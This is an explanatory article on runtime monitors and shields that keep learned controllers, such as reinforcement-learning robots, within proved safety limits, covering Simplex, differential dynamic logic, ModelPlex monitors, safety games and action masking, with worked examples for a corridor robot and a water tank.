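# Runtime monitors and shields for learned controllers: how they intervene, how they are compiled and what they guarantee

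## What are runtime monitors and shields, and why do learned controllers need them?

Runtime monitors and shields are safety components for machines that run on learned software, such as robots and drones. The program that chooses the machine's actions is usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a specification. A runtime monitor checks each action after the program chooses it and substitutes a safe action if the check fails. A shield removes unsafe actions before the program chooses. Both can come with a mathematical proof of safety even when nobody has proved anything about the network.

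### The control loop and how training fills it

Control engineers call the physical system under control, together with its surroundings, the *plant*. For a robot in a corridor, the plant includes the wheels, motors, floor and walls. For safety purposes, the plant's *state* at any moment may be described by just a couple of numbers, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest wall. A *controller* reads the state from sensors and picks an *action*, such as a new speed. The motors carry out the action, the plant moves, and the sensors read the new state. Each round is a *control cycle*. The controller cannot influence events between decisions, so a safety argument needs an upper limit on how long a cycle can last.

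Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the standard account. After every action the controller receives the new state and a number, the *reward*. Training looks for the *policy*, a mapping from states to actions, that has the highest expected *return*

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

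where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A designer who wants a drone to deliver parcels might reward each delivery and subtract something for each collision.

Early in training, a controller has to try actions before it has learned their consequences, and some of them will be unsafe. The harder problem is that a fully trained controller can be unsafe too, and its average score will hardly show it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a controller to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. After 300,000 training episodes, the body still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even if each fall wiped out an episode's entire reward, falls at that rate would lower the average by less than 0.001%, too little to notice on a training curve.

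The same arithmetic limits testing. To be reasonably confident that a controller fails less than once in a given number of trials, a tester needs at least that many trials. A car maker who wants to confirm fewer than one crash per 100 million miles would have to drive at least 100 million miles. Uesato and colleagues found failures much faster by training a second network on the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid controller and using it to pick difficult starting poses. Their median search took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But this method cannot establish that no failures remain, and it relies on the finished controller failing in much the same ways as its predecessors.

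A heavier penalty for collisions can make them rarer on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller will avoid them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways this approach can fail. The designer may leave a case out of the reward, and even a controller trained on a faultless reward may later meet states that training never covered. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a controller that has stopped exploring and only takes the best action it knows. Where an unsafe action does little damage, Krasowski and colleagues see a lot of potential in penalties and similar methods, because these don't need the model of the plant that a monitor or shield with a proof requires.

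### Safety, models and looking ahead

A *safety property* states that something bad never happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below one litre, and a more complicated one of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If a machine violates a safety property, it does so at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment is enough to prove it. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because however long the drone has been flying, it may still arrive. A machine can satisfy some safety properties by doing nothing, as a robot that never moves will never drive into anything.

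A check that acts before damage occurs has to predict it, so it needs a *model* of the plant, which is a mathematical description of how the state can change under each action. For a moving robot, the model is typically a set of differential equations. It must include everything the real plant could do that affects safety, but it can omit other details. Könighofer and colleagues, whose running example is a delivery drone, leave out the temperature and the drone's destination because neither affects whether the drone crashes. Any proof about a monitor or shield holds relative to the model, so it doesn't cover hazards the model lacks.

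A runtime monitor must detect danger while there is still time to avoid it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. A check that only detects collisions would pass this car, even though no action can now save it. A car at speed $v$ that can brake with deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres. A useful check therefore compares the stopping distance with the distance to the wall, and fails while the car can still stop in time. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before there is anything abnormal to detect.

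Proofs of safety make this precise with an *invariant*, a condition on the state that implies safety and holds at the start. If the condition holds when a control cycle begins, it must also hold when the cycle ends, whichever permitted action the controller takes. By induction, it then holds after every cycle.

For a car approaching a wall, "the car can still stop in time" can be an invariant, provided that the controller brakes when it should. "The car has not hit the wall" is too weak, because a car two feet away and unable to stop satisfies it but soon won't. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the stopping condition for a train that must halt before a given point on the track. In the paper's model, the train may accelerate only if it could do so for a whole control cycle and still brake in time. Otherwise it has to brake.

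### A robot and a threshold of 5.5 centimetres

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses an even simpler running example, a robot driving down a corridor toward an obstacle. VeriPhy is a chain of tools that turns a proved model into machine code. The model is written in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for proving properties of programs that interact with systems governed by differential equations.

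Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $V$ the robot's top speed and $\varepsilon$ the longest possible time between two decisions. If $d \ge \varepsilon V$, the robot may drive at any speed $v$ from 0 to $V$. It may always stop, and it must stop if $d < \varepsilon V$. After each decision, the distance shrinks at the rate $v$ until the controller runs again, at most $\varepsilon$ later.

In this model, the safety property $d \ge 0$ itself works as the invariant. Suppose it holds at the start of a cycle. If the robot drives, it had at least $\varepsilon V$ of room and uses at most $\varepsilon V$, so $d$ cannot drop below zero. If it stops, $d$ does not change. The invariant does not need to include a stopping distance, as the car's did, because the model lets the robot stop instantly. Only the test $d \ge \varepsilon V$ has to account for how far the robot could travel before the next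 cycle.

The robot in the experiment was a GoPiGo3, an off-the-shelf model built around a Raspberry Pi computer, with a top speed of 25 cm/s. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent reading the distance sensor through a Python driver. With $V = 25$ cm/s and $\varepsilon = 0.22$ s, the threshold $\varepsilon V$ is 5.5 cm.

So at 6 cm the robot may go at full speed, because it will still be at least half a centimetre from the obstacle when the controller next runs. At 5 cm the same speed could make it hit the obstacle. The rule is stricter than necessary, because at 5 cm it also forbids a speed of 10 cm/s, which would move the robot only 2.2 cm in that time. A more *permissive* rule, meaning one that rejects fewer safe actions, would compare the distance with $\varepsilon$ times the proposed speed. The real robot also can't stop instantly. It rolls about 2.5 cm when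 stopping from full speed, and the team built that margin into the sensed distance so that the model would still fit.

The controllers in the experiment followed simple fixed rules, not learned ones. The same proof would hold if a neural network replaced them, because the test uses only the distance and the proposed speed.

### Before the choice or after it

Suppose such a network controls the robot 5 cm from the obstacle and would choose a speed of 25 cm/s if unrestricted. From here on, a *runtime monitor* is a mechanism that checks each action after the network proposes it, and a *shield* is one that limits the network's options beforehand. If the proposed action fails the check, the monitor sends the motors a *fallback* instead, which is an action already proved safe in the model, in this case a speed of zero. The shield allows only a speed of zero at 5 cm, and every speed up to 25 cm/s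 at 6 cm. Either mechanism stops the robot at 5 cm.

The literature does not use the two words this way with any consistency. Many authors say "shield" for both, and others avoid both words.

| Work | Check after the choice (here: runtime monitor) | Restriction before the choice (here: shield) |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | post-posed shield | preemptive shield |
| Könighofer and colleagues | post-shield | pre-shield |
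| Krasowski and colleagues | action replacement or action projection | action masking |
| Bohrer and colleagues | controller monitor with a fallback, inside a "sandbox" | no separate term |
| Feng and colleagues | shield | no separate term |
| Hobbs and colleagues | run time assurance | no separate term |

Usage varies even within one school. The dL researchers mostly speak of monitors and sandboxes, but Feng and colleagues, who work in dL, extract a runtime monitor from a proof and then use it "as a shield". In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues had already attached a "safety shield" to a hardware design. It watched the design's outputs and corrected the erroneous ones, so it was also a monitor by the definition above.

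More recent work has not settled the terminology. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, uses "shield" for a component that rejects or replaces an unsafe command, "safety filter" for one that changes the command as little as possible, and "runtime assurance" for a switch to a trusted backup controller. All three act after the learned controller has chosen a command. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) warns that "supervisor", in work on large general-purpose models, often means a second model that criticises the first, with no certified guarantee.

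Some monitors, called *passive monitors*, only raise alarms. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, develops "runtime monitoring" methods that detect a robot's impending failure from inconsistencies in its behaviour and from a lack of progress on its task. Detection is useful, particularly where nobody has a model good enough to prove anything, but a person or another system has to respond. Much of the older field of runtime verification compares a record of events with a specification. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that with a learning system it may be too late to act once the record begins to show a violation, as in the earlier example of the car two feet from the wall.

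Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with an incident that involved both kinds of protection. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit voice called out the altitude and then told him to pull up, while an instructor shouted over the radio. He was unconscious and could not respond, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved him by taking over the controls, rolling the wings level and pulling the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller here was a human, but this kind of override does not depend on how the controller makes its choices, so engineers can put the same arrangement around a neural network.

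### The rule and the program

Whether a monitored or shielded machine's rule is safe in the model is a separate question from whether the running program implements that rule. For the robot, the induction above answers the first question using $d \ge \varepsilon V$ and an equation of motion. It does not address the second, which is about the code.

A monitor's rule can be right even if the program that implements it is wrong, and vice versa. A correctly compiled program that tests for 3 cm instead of 5.5 cm will let the robot drive into the obstacle. A program that starts from the right rule can do the same if it mixes up its units. The VeriPhy robot measures distance in micrometres, so a programmer who compared that number with 55, meaning millimetres, would allow full speed a tenth of a millimetre from the obstacle. Bohrer and colleagues are also concerned with subtler gaps. The proof is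 about real numbers, while the robot's processor calculates with fixed-length machine words, and the model leaves the choice of speed open where machine code must pick one.

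## How does a runtime monitor decide to override an action?

In every control cycle, a runtime monitor checks whether the proposed action meets a condition, and it needs a substitute ready in case the action doesn't. Checks and substitutes of this kind are older than learned controllers.

### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

The best-known early design is the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. It was originally meant to let factories and armed forces upgrade control software without shutting anything down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains why this was difficult with the usual safeguard, which ran copies of one program on several computers and followed the majority. If an engineer upgrades a minority of the computers, the rest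 outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If the engineer upgrades a majority and the new version has a bug, the system follows the faulty output.

Simplex instead pairs a complex controller, which performs well but may contain errors, with a simple, trusted one. The complex controller runs the plant, and a switching rule hands control to the simple one while it can still take over safely. To demonstrate this, Sha and colleagues had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it was running, even by adding bugs. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

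In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha proposes a switching rule that tests whether the simple controller could still stabilise the plant after a command from the complex controller. If it might not be able to, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, the system accepts it. This test is weaker than determining whether the command is correct, which is often impossible. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

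The rule is useless if the complex controller can bypass it. In the 1995 design, the complex controller communicates with the outside world only through the trusted unit. The trusted unit can also have priority on the processor, so that a runaway program cannot stop it from running in time.

Simplex does not specify how to establish that the switching rule is correct. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) call the states from which the trusted controller can keep the plant safe the *recoverable region*. They point out that the original Simplex work and many recent papers assume a verified trusted controller and a correct switching rule. Proving these is hard because the trusted controller has to keep the plant safe indefinitely, and small overestimates in the analysis can accumulate until the proof fails.

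Yang, Islam and colleagues address this gap in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* by establishing the region with barrier certificates, which are functions whose values separate the states the plant can reach from the unsafe ones. The dL researchers instead prove that a model of the whole control loop is safe, then derive the monitor's condition from that model by further proof. Designing the trusted controller is also still a research problem. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods set no deadline for bringing the plant back on course.

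### Reading the safety formula

A safety theorem in dL typically has this form:

$$\textit{init} \rightarrow [(\textit{ctrl};\ \textit{plant})^*]\ \textit{safe}$$

Here *init* is a condition on the starting state, and the arrow means "if … then". The square brackets contain a program and mean that the condition following them holds after every possible run of that program. The semicolon means "and then", so the controller chooses an action and then the plant moves. The star repeats this pair any number of times, including zero. The whole formula means that if *init* holds at the start, *safe* holds however long the machine runs.

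For the corridor robot, *safe* is $d \ge 0$, and *init* is the same condition together with $V \ge 0$ and $\varepsilon \ge 0$. Bohrer and colleagues write the two programs as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{ctrl} &\equiv (\textit{drive} \cup \textit{stop});\ t := 0\\
\textit{drive} &\equiv\ ?(d \ge \varepsilon V);\ v := *;\ ?(0 \le v \le V)\\
\textit{stop} &\equiv v := 0\\
\textit{plant} &\equiv \{d' = -v,\ t' = 1\ \&\ t \le \varepsilon\}
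\end{aligned}
$$

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\textit{drive} \cup \textit{stop}$ | run either one |
| $?(d \ge \varepsilon V)$ | continue only if the condition is true; otherwise discard this run |
| $v := 0$ | set the speed to zero |
| $v := *$ | set the speed to any real number |
| $d' = -v$ | the distance shrinks at rate $v$ |
| $t' = 1\ \&\ t \le \varepsilon$ | a stopwatch runs, and the motion must end by time $\varepsilon$ |

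The motion in *plant* can last for any time up to $\varepsilon$, so a run can end at any point in the robot's movement. A condition that holds after every run therefore holds throughout the movement.

Discarded runs do not count against safety, so a model can be proved safe even if it sometimes leaves the robot with no permitted action. For example, if *ctrl* contained only *drive*, the first test would fail at 5 cm and every run from there would be discarded, but the theorem would still be provable. The *stop* branch prevents this because it has no test, so the robot always has at least one permitted action.

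To prove the theorem, a person supplies an invariant *inv* to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. For models as simple as the robot's, KeYmaera X can usually complete the proof automatically.

### Why the controller in the model leaves choices open

At 6 cm, *ctrl* has a separate run for every speed from 0 to 25 cm/s, whereas an ordinary control program would pick one. Programs like *ctrl* are called *nondeterministic*. The model leaves the choice of speed open, without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to cover every possible choice.

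This is why the proof still holds when a neural network chooses the action, and why engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer note that a proof establishes that a set of actions is safe but usually gives no help in finding the most efficient one, which reinforcement learning can do.

The network may also propose an action outside the set. The monitor has to detect this using only the current state and the proposed action.

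### From a proved model to a formula

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive the monitor's condition from the model. In its running example, a controller sets the flow $f$ into a water tank (negative when draining) and must keep the water level $x$ between 0 and a maximum $m$.

To be useful, the condition a monitor checks while the machine runs has to include the proposed action. Checking only *safe* would come too late, as it did for the car two feet from the wall. Checking *inv* is no better for the tank, because both conditions are $0 \le x \le m$, which a full tank satisfies even with the inlet wide open. Likewise, the robot at 5 cm satisfies $d \ge 0$ whatever speed the network proposes.

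Let $x$ now stand for the values of all the variables before the controller acts, and $x^+$ for their values afterwards. For the robot, $x^+$ consists of $d^+$, $v^+$ and $t^+$, where $v^+$ is the proposed speed. A change from $x$ to $x^+$ agrees with the model if the model has at least one run that produces it. In dL, angle brackets mean "after at least one run", so the condition is

$$\langle(\textit{ctrl};\ \textit{plant})^*\rangle\,(x = x^+)$$

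The safety theorem, which used square brackets, means that every run of the model is safe. The formula with angle brackets is true when the observed change is one of those runs. If both hold, the observed change is safe.

As it stands, this formula would be a correct monitor but a very slow one. A computer would have to search through repetitions and choices and solve differential equations, all within a fraction of a second. Mitsch and Platzer therefore replace it with simpler formulas that imply it. One repetition is enough to explain one control cycle, so the star can go. The plant's motion may last zero seconds, so the controller's step alone also counts as a run, provided that it respects the plant's time limit $t \le \varepsilon$. That leaves

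$$\langle\textit{ctrl}\rangle\,(x = x^+ \wedge t \le \varepsilon)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Although *plant* has disappeared from the formula, the physics still matters. If *ctrl* permits the action, the original theorem already covers everything the modelled plant could do next.

In the last step, KeYmaera X removes the program by replacing each instruction with the arithmetic it stands for. A choice becomes "or", a test becomes "and", and $v := *$ becomes "there is some $v$". Formally, the prover is trying to prove the formula for all values of $x$ and $x^+$, which must fail because some actions are not permitted. The prover drops whatever is always true, and whatever it cannot prove becomes the monitor. During operation, the monitor checks the remaining conditions for the current values, which in effect completes the proof for that control cycle.

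Most of the difficult computation happens before the machine starts. Deciding whether a formula of real arithmetic holds for all values can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but evaluating it for one set of numbers takes time proportional to its length. Mitsch and Platzer tried the method on existing models of cruise control, a speed limiter, the European train control system and a robot avoiding collisions. The safety proofs ranged from 38 steps for a water tank to 3,350 for the robot, and KeYmaera X could derive monitors from such models automatically.

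### The robot's monitor, with numbers

For the corridor robot, the formula before the last step is

$$\langle(\textit{drive} \cup \textit{stop});\ t := 0\rangle\,(d^+ = d \wedge v^+ = v \wedge t^+ = t \wedge t \le \varepsilon)$$

The choice splits it into two cases. In the *drive* case, the first test contributes $d \ge \varepsilon V$. The next two instructions require some speed $v$ between 0 and $V$, and $v^+ = v$ identifies it as the proposed speed, so $0 \le v^+ \le V$. In the *stop* case, the proposed speed must be zero. Both cases reset the stopwatch, so $t^+ = 0$, and neither changes the distance. With the model's assumptions about its constants added, the result is the *controller monitor*, where $\vee$ means "or":

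$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{ctrlMon} \equiv\ &\big((d \ge \varepsilon V \wedge 0 \le v^+ \le V) \vee v^+ = 0\big)\\
&\wedge\ 0 \le \varepsilon \wedge V \ge 0 \wedge t^+ = 0 \wedge d^+ = d
\end{aligned}
$$

The condition $d^+ = d$ in the second line would catch a controller that made the obstacle seem farther away by overwriting the distance.

With the threshold $\varepsilon V$ at 5.5 cm, as before, the monitor gives these results if the conditions in the second line hold:

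| Distance | Proposed speed | Farthest travel in one cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 25 cm/s | 5.5 cm | pass |
| 6 cm | 10 cm/s | 2.2 cm | pass |
| 6 cm | 30 cm/s | 6.6 cm | reject |
| 5 cm | 25 cm/s | 5.5 cm | reject |
| 5 cm | 10 cm/s | 2.2 cm | reject |
| 5 cm | 0 cm/s | 0 cm | pass |

Bohrer and colleagues tested the monitor with a deliberately faulty controller that jumped to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The fallback took over below the 5.5 cm threshold because the monitor runs only once per cycle, so the robot can cross the threshold between checks.

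In a simulation, the team made the controller fail much earlier, at about 50 cm, by having it command top speed continually. The monitor did not intervene until the robot was close to the threshold, because top speed is permitted at 50 cm. A controller monitor checks whether the controller's actions stay within the model, so it does not override a broken controller until one of those actions falls outside the model.

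### Rejecting safe actions

The monitor rejects the harmless speed of 10 cm/s at a distance of 5 cm because the guard $d \ge \varepsilon V$ uses the top speed instead of the proposed one. A rejection means that the model does not permit the action, but the action may still be safe. The monitor would also reject reversing away from the obstacle, even though the robot's motors can do it, because the model has no negative speeds and the proof doesn't cover whatever might be behind the robot.

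The water tank has a more permissive rule. Its controller may choose any flow with

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon}$$

so the limit depends on how much room is left. If a 10-litre tank holds 9 litres and decisions come at most two seconds apart, the controller may still add up to half a litre per second. For the robot, the more permissive rule from the first section, $\varepsilon v \le d$, works the same way. At 5 cm it would allow speeds up to about 22.7 cm/s. No rule could safely allow more, since at any higher speed a cycle of the full 0.22 seconds would end in a collision. The designer would have to prove the new model safe, and could then have ModelPlex derive the new monitor.

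A model can also be strict because it lists too few actions. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer model a car that may only accelerate at a fixed rate $A$ or brake at a fixed rate $B$, while a disturbance of up to $D$ pushes it forward. With the car at position $p$, an obstacle at $o$ and decisions at most $T$ apart, it may accelerate only if

$$o - \Big(p + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}(A + D)T^2\Big) > \frac{(v + (A + D)T)^2}{2(B - D)}$$

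The left side is the distance remaining after a full cycle of acceleration, and the right side is the braking distance from the car's speed at the end of that cycle. A car at 10 m/s with $T = 0.5$ s and $A = 2$, $B = 6$ and $D = 1$ m/s² needs about 18.6 metres to accelerate safely for a cycle, but only about 16.2 metres to coast. At 17 metres the car could therefore coast safely, but the monitor allows only braking because the model does not include coasting.

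ModelPlex can also make the monitor stricter when it simplifies the formula. Each simpler formula implies the one before it, but the reverse may not hold, so the monitor may reject actions that the model permits. Fulton and Platzer call these rejections false alarms. For the corridor robot, simplification adds no strictness, so all of it comes from the model.

In Simplex systems, too, the trusted controller takes over more often than it needs to when the proof yields too small a recoverable region. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these interruptions by continuing the proof while the plant operates. When the complex controller is about to take the plant out of the known region, the trusted one takes over as usual. The system then analyses the state that the rejected command would have led to. If it can prove that the trusted controller would have kept the plant safe from there, it adds that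 state to the region and will not interfere the next time. If it can't, it looks for a short sequence of commands that would bring the plant back into the region.

### What makes a fallback safe

Once the monitor has rejected an action, the machine still has to do something. Bohrer and colleagues state exactly what the substitute must satisfy:

$$\textit{inv} \rightarrow [x^+ := \textit{fallback}(x)]\ \textit{ctrlMon}(x, x^+)$$

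The fallback must also pass the monitor from every state in the invariant. The robot's fallback sets the speed to zero and resets the stopwatch. This satisfies the $v^+ = 0$ case at any distance, so the fallback meets this requirement.

"Slow down to 5 cm/s" would not qualify as a fallback. It passes at 6 cm from the obstacle but fails at 5 cm, and at half a centimetre it could cause a collision, since the robot can travel 1.1 cm in one cycle. A fallback has to be safe in every state of the invariant, not just those a designer expects, because the learned controller may propose a bad action in any of them.

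Outside the invariant, the condition requires nothing. The car shows why this is reasonable. Its fallback is to brake, and the braking case of its monitor requires

$$o - p > \frac{v^2}{2(B - D)}$$

which means that the car can still stop before the obstacle. A car at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop with the numbers above. At 8 metres, braking would fail the check, but so would everything else. The monitor's job is to keep the car from getting into that state. Every action that passes the monitor, including the fallback, leads to a state in the invariant at the end of the cycle, so the fallback is available again in the next one. This reasoning assumes that the plant moves as modelled. A separate check on the observed motion, the plant monitor, covers the case where it does not.

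The fallback lasts for one cycle. In the next cycle the learned controller proposes another action, and the system executes it if it passes. The system may also use the fallback when the proposed action would have been safe. This reduces performance but not safety, and it is useful when rounding prevents the processor from determining whether the condition holds.

A fallback that meets the condition may still leave the machine stuck. At 5 cm from a fixed obstacle, the monitor only allows the corridor robot to stop. The distance then stays the same, so the monitor keeps rejecting every other speed in later cycles. The theorem still holds because the stationary robot doesn't hit the obstacle. When the team moved the obstacle away in one trial, the robot followed it.

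## How does a shield work out which actions to allow?

The corridor robot's monitor came from a proof, and a person had to supply the invariant. Researchers usually build a shield instead by having a program search a finite model of the plant for every state from which the machine can stay safe indefinitely. The shield then allows only actions that keep the machine in those states. The method comes from *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of control programs from logical specifications, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning.

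### Turning a safety rule into a game

The method needs a safety specification and a model of the plant. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The controller opens and closes an inlet valve. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

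They write these rules in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** means "at every step from now on" and **X** means "at the next step". With one step per second, the wear rule for closing the valve is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\textit{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\textit{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\textit{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\textit{close})\big)$$

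So whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for two more.

Checking this rule requires knowing both the present valve setting and when the valve last changed. A standard algorithm therefore translates the formula into a *safety automaton*, a finite set of states with a rule for moving between them after each observation and action. Here the state shows how long the valve has had its current setting. If the valve changes too early, the automaton moves to an error state.

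A second automaton, the *abstraction*, models how the plant can respond to each action. It can be very coarse. In another of the team's experiments, a simulated car learned to drive around a block, and its shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

The program combines the two automata into a *safety game*, in which each state consists of one state from each automaton. The controller picks the actions, and its opponent, the environment, picks the plant's responses from those in the abstraction. The controller loses if the specification's automaton ever reaches its error state. Treating the environment as an opponent makes the guarantee cover every response in the abstraction.

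The tank's game has 602 states. One of them is a "paradise state", which the game enters if the plant does something that the abstraction rules out. The controller then wins automatically, because the shield only has to work for plants that fit the abstraction.

### Finding the winning region

The *winning region* $W$ is the set of states from which the controller can guarantee that it never loses, whatever the environment does. A small example shows how to compute it. A vehicle is $d$ cells from a wall and has speed $v$, which can be 0, 1 or 2. At each step the controller lowers the speed by 1, keeps it the same or raises it by 1, always staying between 0 and 2. The vehicle then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if $d$ becomes negative.

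The computation works backwards from the crashes. In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues call a state *dangerous* if the environment can force a violation from it. The program starts with the set $D_0$ of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state that offers no escape:

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s \mid \text{for every action, some response leads from } s \text{ into } D_i \,\}$$

When a pass adds nothing new, the set has reached a *fixed point*, and the remaining states form $W$. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the game.

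For the vehicle, $D_0$ contains all states with $d < 0$. The first pass adds one state, $d = 0$ with $v = 2$, because even if the vehicle slows down from there, its new speed is 1 and it hits the wall. At $d = 0$ and $v = 1$ it can still stop in time. The second pass adds nothing, because every other state has an action that avoids both a crash and the newly added state. The winning region is therefore $d \ge 0$ at speeds 0 and 1, and $d \ge 1$ at speed 2.

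These limits are stopping distances. A vehicle that loses one unit of speed per step travels $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ cells before it stops, which gives 0, 0 and 1 for the three speeds. The program derived this condition without being given it. The winning region is also the largest possible invariant, since the environment can force a crash from any state outside it.

The shield needs one more rule. If $g$ is the current game state, $l$ the latest observation and $\delta(g, l, a)$ the game state that follows action $a$, the allowed actions are

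$$\{\, a \mid \delta(g, l, a) \in W \,\}$$

In this version of the game, the plant's response to an action is the next observation. A state belongs to $W$ only if the controller has a safe action for every possible next observation, so the rule covers all responses.

For the vehicle, the rule gives these results, with each new state written as (distance, speed):

| Current state | Slow down | Hold speed | Speed up |
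|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 0), allowed | (2, 1), allowed | (1, 2), allowed |
| (2, 1) | (2, 0), allowed | (1, 1), allowed | (0, 2), blocked |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1), allowed | (0, 2), blocked | not available |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1), allowed | (−1, 2), blocked | not available |

Speeding up at (2, 1) brings the vehicle right up to the wall at speed 2 without a crash, but the vehicle then can't avoid crashing on the next step.

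So far, each action has led to only one possible next state. Now suppose that the road slopes, so the vehicle may roll one extra cell in any step in which it moves. Slowing down from speed 2 can now use up two cells, so the winning region at that speed shrinks to $d \ge 2$. At (4, 1), speeding up leads to either (2, 2) or (1, 2). Only (2, 2) is in the winning region, so the shield blocks the action, even if the vehicle rarely rolls the extra cell. Some other shields tolerate a small risk.

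The water tank's shield accounts for later steps in the same way, using two limits that don't appear in the specification. It prevents the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield requires the valve to be open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because once closed, the valve must stay closed while up to 3 litres drain out.

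Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always has at least one action to allow, because every state in the winning region has, by definition, an action that leads to a state in the region whatever the plant does.

They also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. If it blocks an action, the environment could force a violation after that action using only responses from the abstraction. Neither the abstraction nor the observations so far rule out a real plant that produces those responses with positive probability, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety. As with a monitor, a coarse model can still lead the shield to block harmless actions.

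### Two places to put the shield

The same winning region can serve before or after the controller's choice. The *preemptive* shield passes the set of allowed actions to the controller. The *post-posed* shield receives the chosen action $a$ and outputs

$$
\begin{cases}
a & \text{if } \delta(g, l, a) \in W\\
a' & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where $a'$ is a substitute that leads to a state in $W$. The post-posed shield is therefore a runtime monitor, with $a'$ as its fallback. Its check comes from solving a game instead of from a proof in dL.

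*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) derives both the preemptive and the post-posed shield from one winning strategy, which assigns a set of safe actions to each state. The preemptive shield is that strategy. The post-posed shield also needs a rule for picking a single action from each set, and the thesis proves that any such rule gives a correct shield that interferes no more than necessary.

If the network proposes speeding up at (2, 1), for example, the post-posed shield could hold the speed or slow down instead. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the controller submit a ranking of actions, so the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one. If the ranking includes every action, the result is the same as when a controller behind a preemptive shield takes the allowed action it ranks highest.

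A preemptive shield requires a controller that can accept restrictions. Könighofer and colleagues note in the 2025 article that widely used learning algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that take a list of forbidden actions, called an *action mask*, as an extra input. Suppose that at (2, 1) the network assigns a probability of 0.2 to slowing down, 0.3 to holding and 0.5 to speeding up. The mask sets the probability of speeding up to zero, and rescaling the other two so that they add up to 1 gives 0.4 for slowing down and 0.6 for holding.

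Current software automates much of this. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one component computes the risk of every action in every state from a model and a safety property. Another wraps the training environment and supplies a mask of true and false values at each step.

A post-posed shield requires no changes to the controller, so engineers can attach it to a network that is already trained and has no input for a mask.

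### Continuous actions

When there are only three actions, a program can test each one against the winning region and build the mask from the results. But the corridor robot can choose any speed from 0 to 25 cm/s, so a program cannot test them all. A monitor only has to test the speed that the network proposes, while a shield needs a description of the whole allowed set and a way to make the network choose from it.

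Designers can divide the range into a few fixed speeds, but Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, warn that this may rule out the best policy. They instead build masks for continuous actions. Their *ray mask* shrinks the full range of actions onto the allowed set, towards the set's centre $c$:

$$a_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{allowed}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c)$$

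Each $\lambda$ is the distance from $c$, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the allowed set or of the full range.

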